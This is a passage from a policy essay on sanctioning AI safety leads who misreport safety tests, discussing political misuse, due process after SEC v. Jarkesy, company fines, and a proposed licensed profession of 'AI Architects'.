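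Political misuse is a harder problem. The US government's AI testing centre is meant to be an independent part of the Commerce Department, but its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. A director hired in April had lost the job within days. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more money and influence, but if officials there could end a safety lead's career, they could pressure anyone who called a politically favoured model unsafe.

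An independent tribunal, narrow grounds and published reasons would reduce this risk but not remove it. A government could still appoint loyal tribunal members or investigate only its critics, and an investigation can be damaging even if it fails. A country that cannot protect the tribunal's independence would be safer with no administrative bar, leaving the worst cases to the ordinary courts.

There is also no settled standard of competence. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely they act, even when they do something as simple as booking a flight. A test that checked only the final booking could miss a serious mistake along the way. The lack of a standard is a strong objection to barring people for incompetence, but a weaker one to barring them for lying about what they tested, because a tribunal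 can establish whether testers worked for four days or six weeks without agreeing on how long they should have worked. Recklessness falls somewhere between the two, and tribunals would find it difficult to judge in some cases.

### Due process and *SEC v. Jarkesy*

The US Constitution would restrict how an agency could run such a test. Due process generally requires the government to give people notice of the case against them and a fair hearing before it stops them from working in their field. An emergency can justify acting first, but only if a prompt hearing follows.

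The right to a jury is a further complication. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury if the SEC seeks to fine them. One of the SEC's own judges had heard the case against George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and the agency had imposed a $300,000 penalty and barred him from much of the securities industry. The majority focused on the fine because courts of law have traditionally imposed fines that punish and deter. It did not decide whether an agency may impose a bar without a jury.

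An AI law should therefore keep bars separate from fines. To fine Anna for fraud, an agency would probably have to sue her in court. A bar meant to protect the public would be easier to defend before a tribunal, especially if the tribunal had considered what she might do next. But that defence would be weaker than in banking or nuclear power, because a bar would take away work people had been free to do without a licence.

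In the most cautious design, the agency would ask a federal judge to bar the person, as the Treasury did with Haider. Judges can usually grant such orders without a jury. This would protect better against political misuse than an agency tribunal, but it could take years, and the person might run safety at several developers in the meantime. For the US, I think the delay is worth accepting at first, with a quick procedure for interim orders. The jury right in *Jarkesy* does not bind states, but they must still provide due process and follow their own constitutions.

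### Alternatives to a bar

Company penalties are the obvious alternative and should remain the usual response to a breach. A regulator does not have to establish which employee knew what, and the organisation that sets the budgets and deadlines pays. But current penalties are small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue of a developer that earns $500 million. Higher fines would give developers a better reason to choose honest safety leads, but a rival might still not find out what Anna had done, and could hire her even if it did.

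A duty that still applies when the person changes jobs, like the one in the Drizly order, suits somebody who was careless but honest. In cases of recklessness, the tribunal should be able to impose such a duty instead of a bar. For example, it could require any developer that hires the person to run safety to pay for outside tests for two years, though this would be a poor substitute for a bar in Anna's case.

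The most ambitious alternative is a licensed profession. In *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*, NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023) propose a legally protected profession of "AI Architects", whose sign-off certain AI systems would need during development and deployment. Members would need approved qualifications and insurance against claims by people they harmed. Their professional duties would take priority over their employer's instructions, and the law would protect them from dismissal for carrying out those duties. A professional body could discipline them and, in the worst cases, a court could strike them off the register, ending their right to practise.

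The proposal draws on professions such as medicine and law. NiFhaolain and colleagues counted 229 regulated professions in Ireland. Of these, 69 required this kind of insurance, and all 69 could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. AI can affect all three. A profession would also give safety leads colleagues outside the company who could support them in a dispute, and experts in the field would judge their conduct.

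But a profession needs agreed qualifications, and AI safety has none. The UK government rejected full registration for NHS managers partly because it would have had to develop qualifications for a very diverse group and find a way to admit people already doing the job without them. Developing qualifications would be harder still in AI safety, where methods may be out of date before the first students graduate. NiFhaolain and colleagues acknowledge that Canada has struggled to regulate software engineers because their work overlaps with other developers' work. Insurers might also refuse to cover catastrophic harm from a frontier model.

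Licensing does not guarantee that a regulator will notice unfit people either. LBC's *Nurses who should have been banned kept working due to regulator failings* reports that the UK's nursing regulator failed for 12 years to assess all health and character declarations properly. The regulator believes that up to 15 nurses or midwives who should have left the register continued to practise. That is a tiny share of more than 860,000 people, but the regulator found the problem only because a member of staff spoke up.

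A barred list is much cheaper than a register of approved professionals but gives employers less information. The managers' union MiP's *Professional regulation still more questions than answers* argues that absence from the NHS list will be evidence of fitness to practise. That evidence will be weak, because absence shows only that nobody has proved serious misconduct. A developer would still have to find out whether a candidate for safety lead could do the job.

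Governments could protect safety leads against dismissal before establishing a profession for them. A safety lead who may lose their career for signing a false report should at least have a legal right to refuse without losing their job.
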